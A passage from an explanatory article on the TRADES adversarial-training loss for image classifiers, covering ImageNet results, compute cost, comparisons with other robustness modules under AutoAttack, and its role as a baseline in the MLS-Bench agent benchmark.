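| with the diffusion term as well | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Their best score, 56.42%, is close to 56.16%, the best score the README lists for networks of the "base" size. TRADES can therefore produce competitive ImageNet models, at least with good pretraining and generated images. But the experiment didn't include the standard adversarial loss for comparison, so it doesn't show whether TRADES helped. The labels could mislead readers on this point, because Huang and colleagues call the plain TRADES rows "AT", for adversarial training, a name that other papers reserve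 for the standard method.

The extra computation TRADES requires is one plausible reason to prefer standard adversarial training on ImageNet. With a ten-step attack, TRADES needs about twelve forward and backward passes for each batch, compared with eleven for the standard loss, because it also trains on the clean images. With a three-step attack it needs five instead of four, so the extra computation rises from about 9% to 25%. TRADES also needs more memory, and larger images leave less of it free. Fine-tuning the same modern network with both losses, with $\beta$ tuned for ImageNet, would show which works better there.

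### TRADES as a baseline and a starting point

Huang and colleagues use TRADES as a component, while other work from 2026 uses it as one of several baselines. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes an add-on module for existing robust networks and tests it on networks trained with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Testing on all three makes it less likely that any improvement comes only from correcting a weakness of one loss.

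The main measure in that comparison counts an image as robust if the network classifies it correctly under FGSM, two PGD attacks and a further gradient-based attack. By this measure, the module improved an 18-layer network from standard adversarial training by 4.99 points on CIFAR-10. Gains on this measure may not carry over to AutoAttack. A rival module, FTA2C, raised a WideResNet-34-10's score on the main measure from 49.27% to 49.73% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.18% to 48.10%. On CIFAR-100, FTA2C lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.63 points.

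MLS-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, also includes TRADES as a method to build on when agents try to improve adversarial training. Stronger weight decay alone once raised the score of TRADES by almost three points, and extra images have raised it by more. Agents, like human researchers, therefore need to compare a new loss with TRADES using the same data, network and training settings before they can attribute an improvement to the loss.
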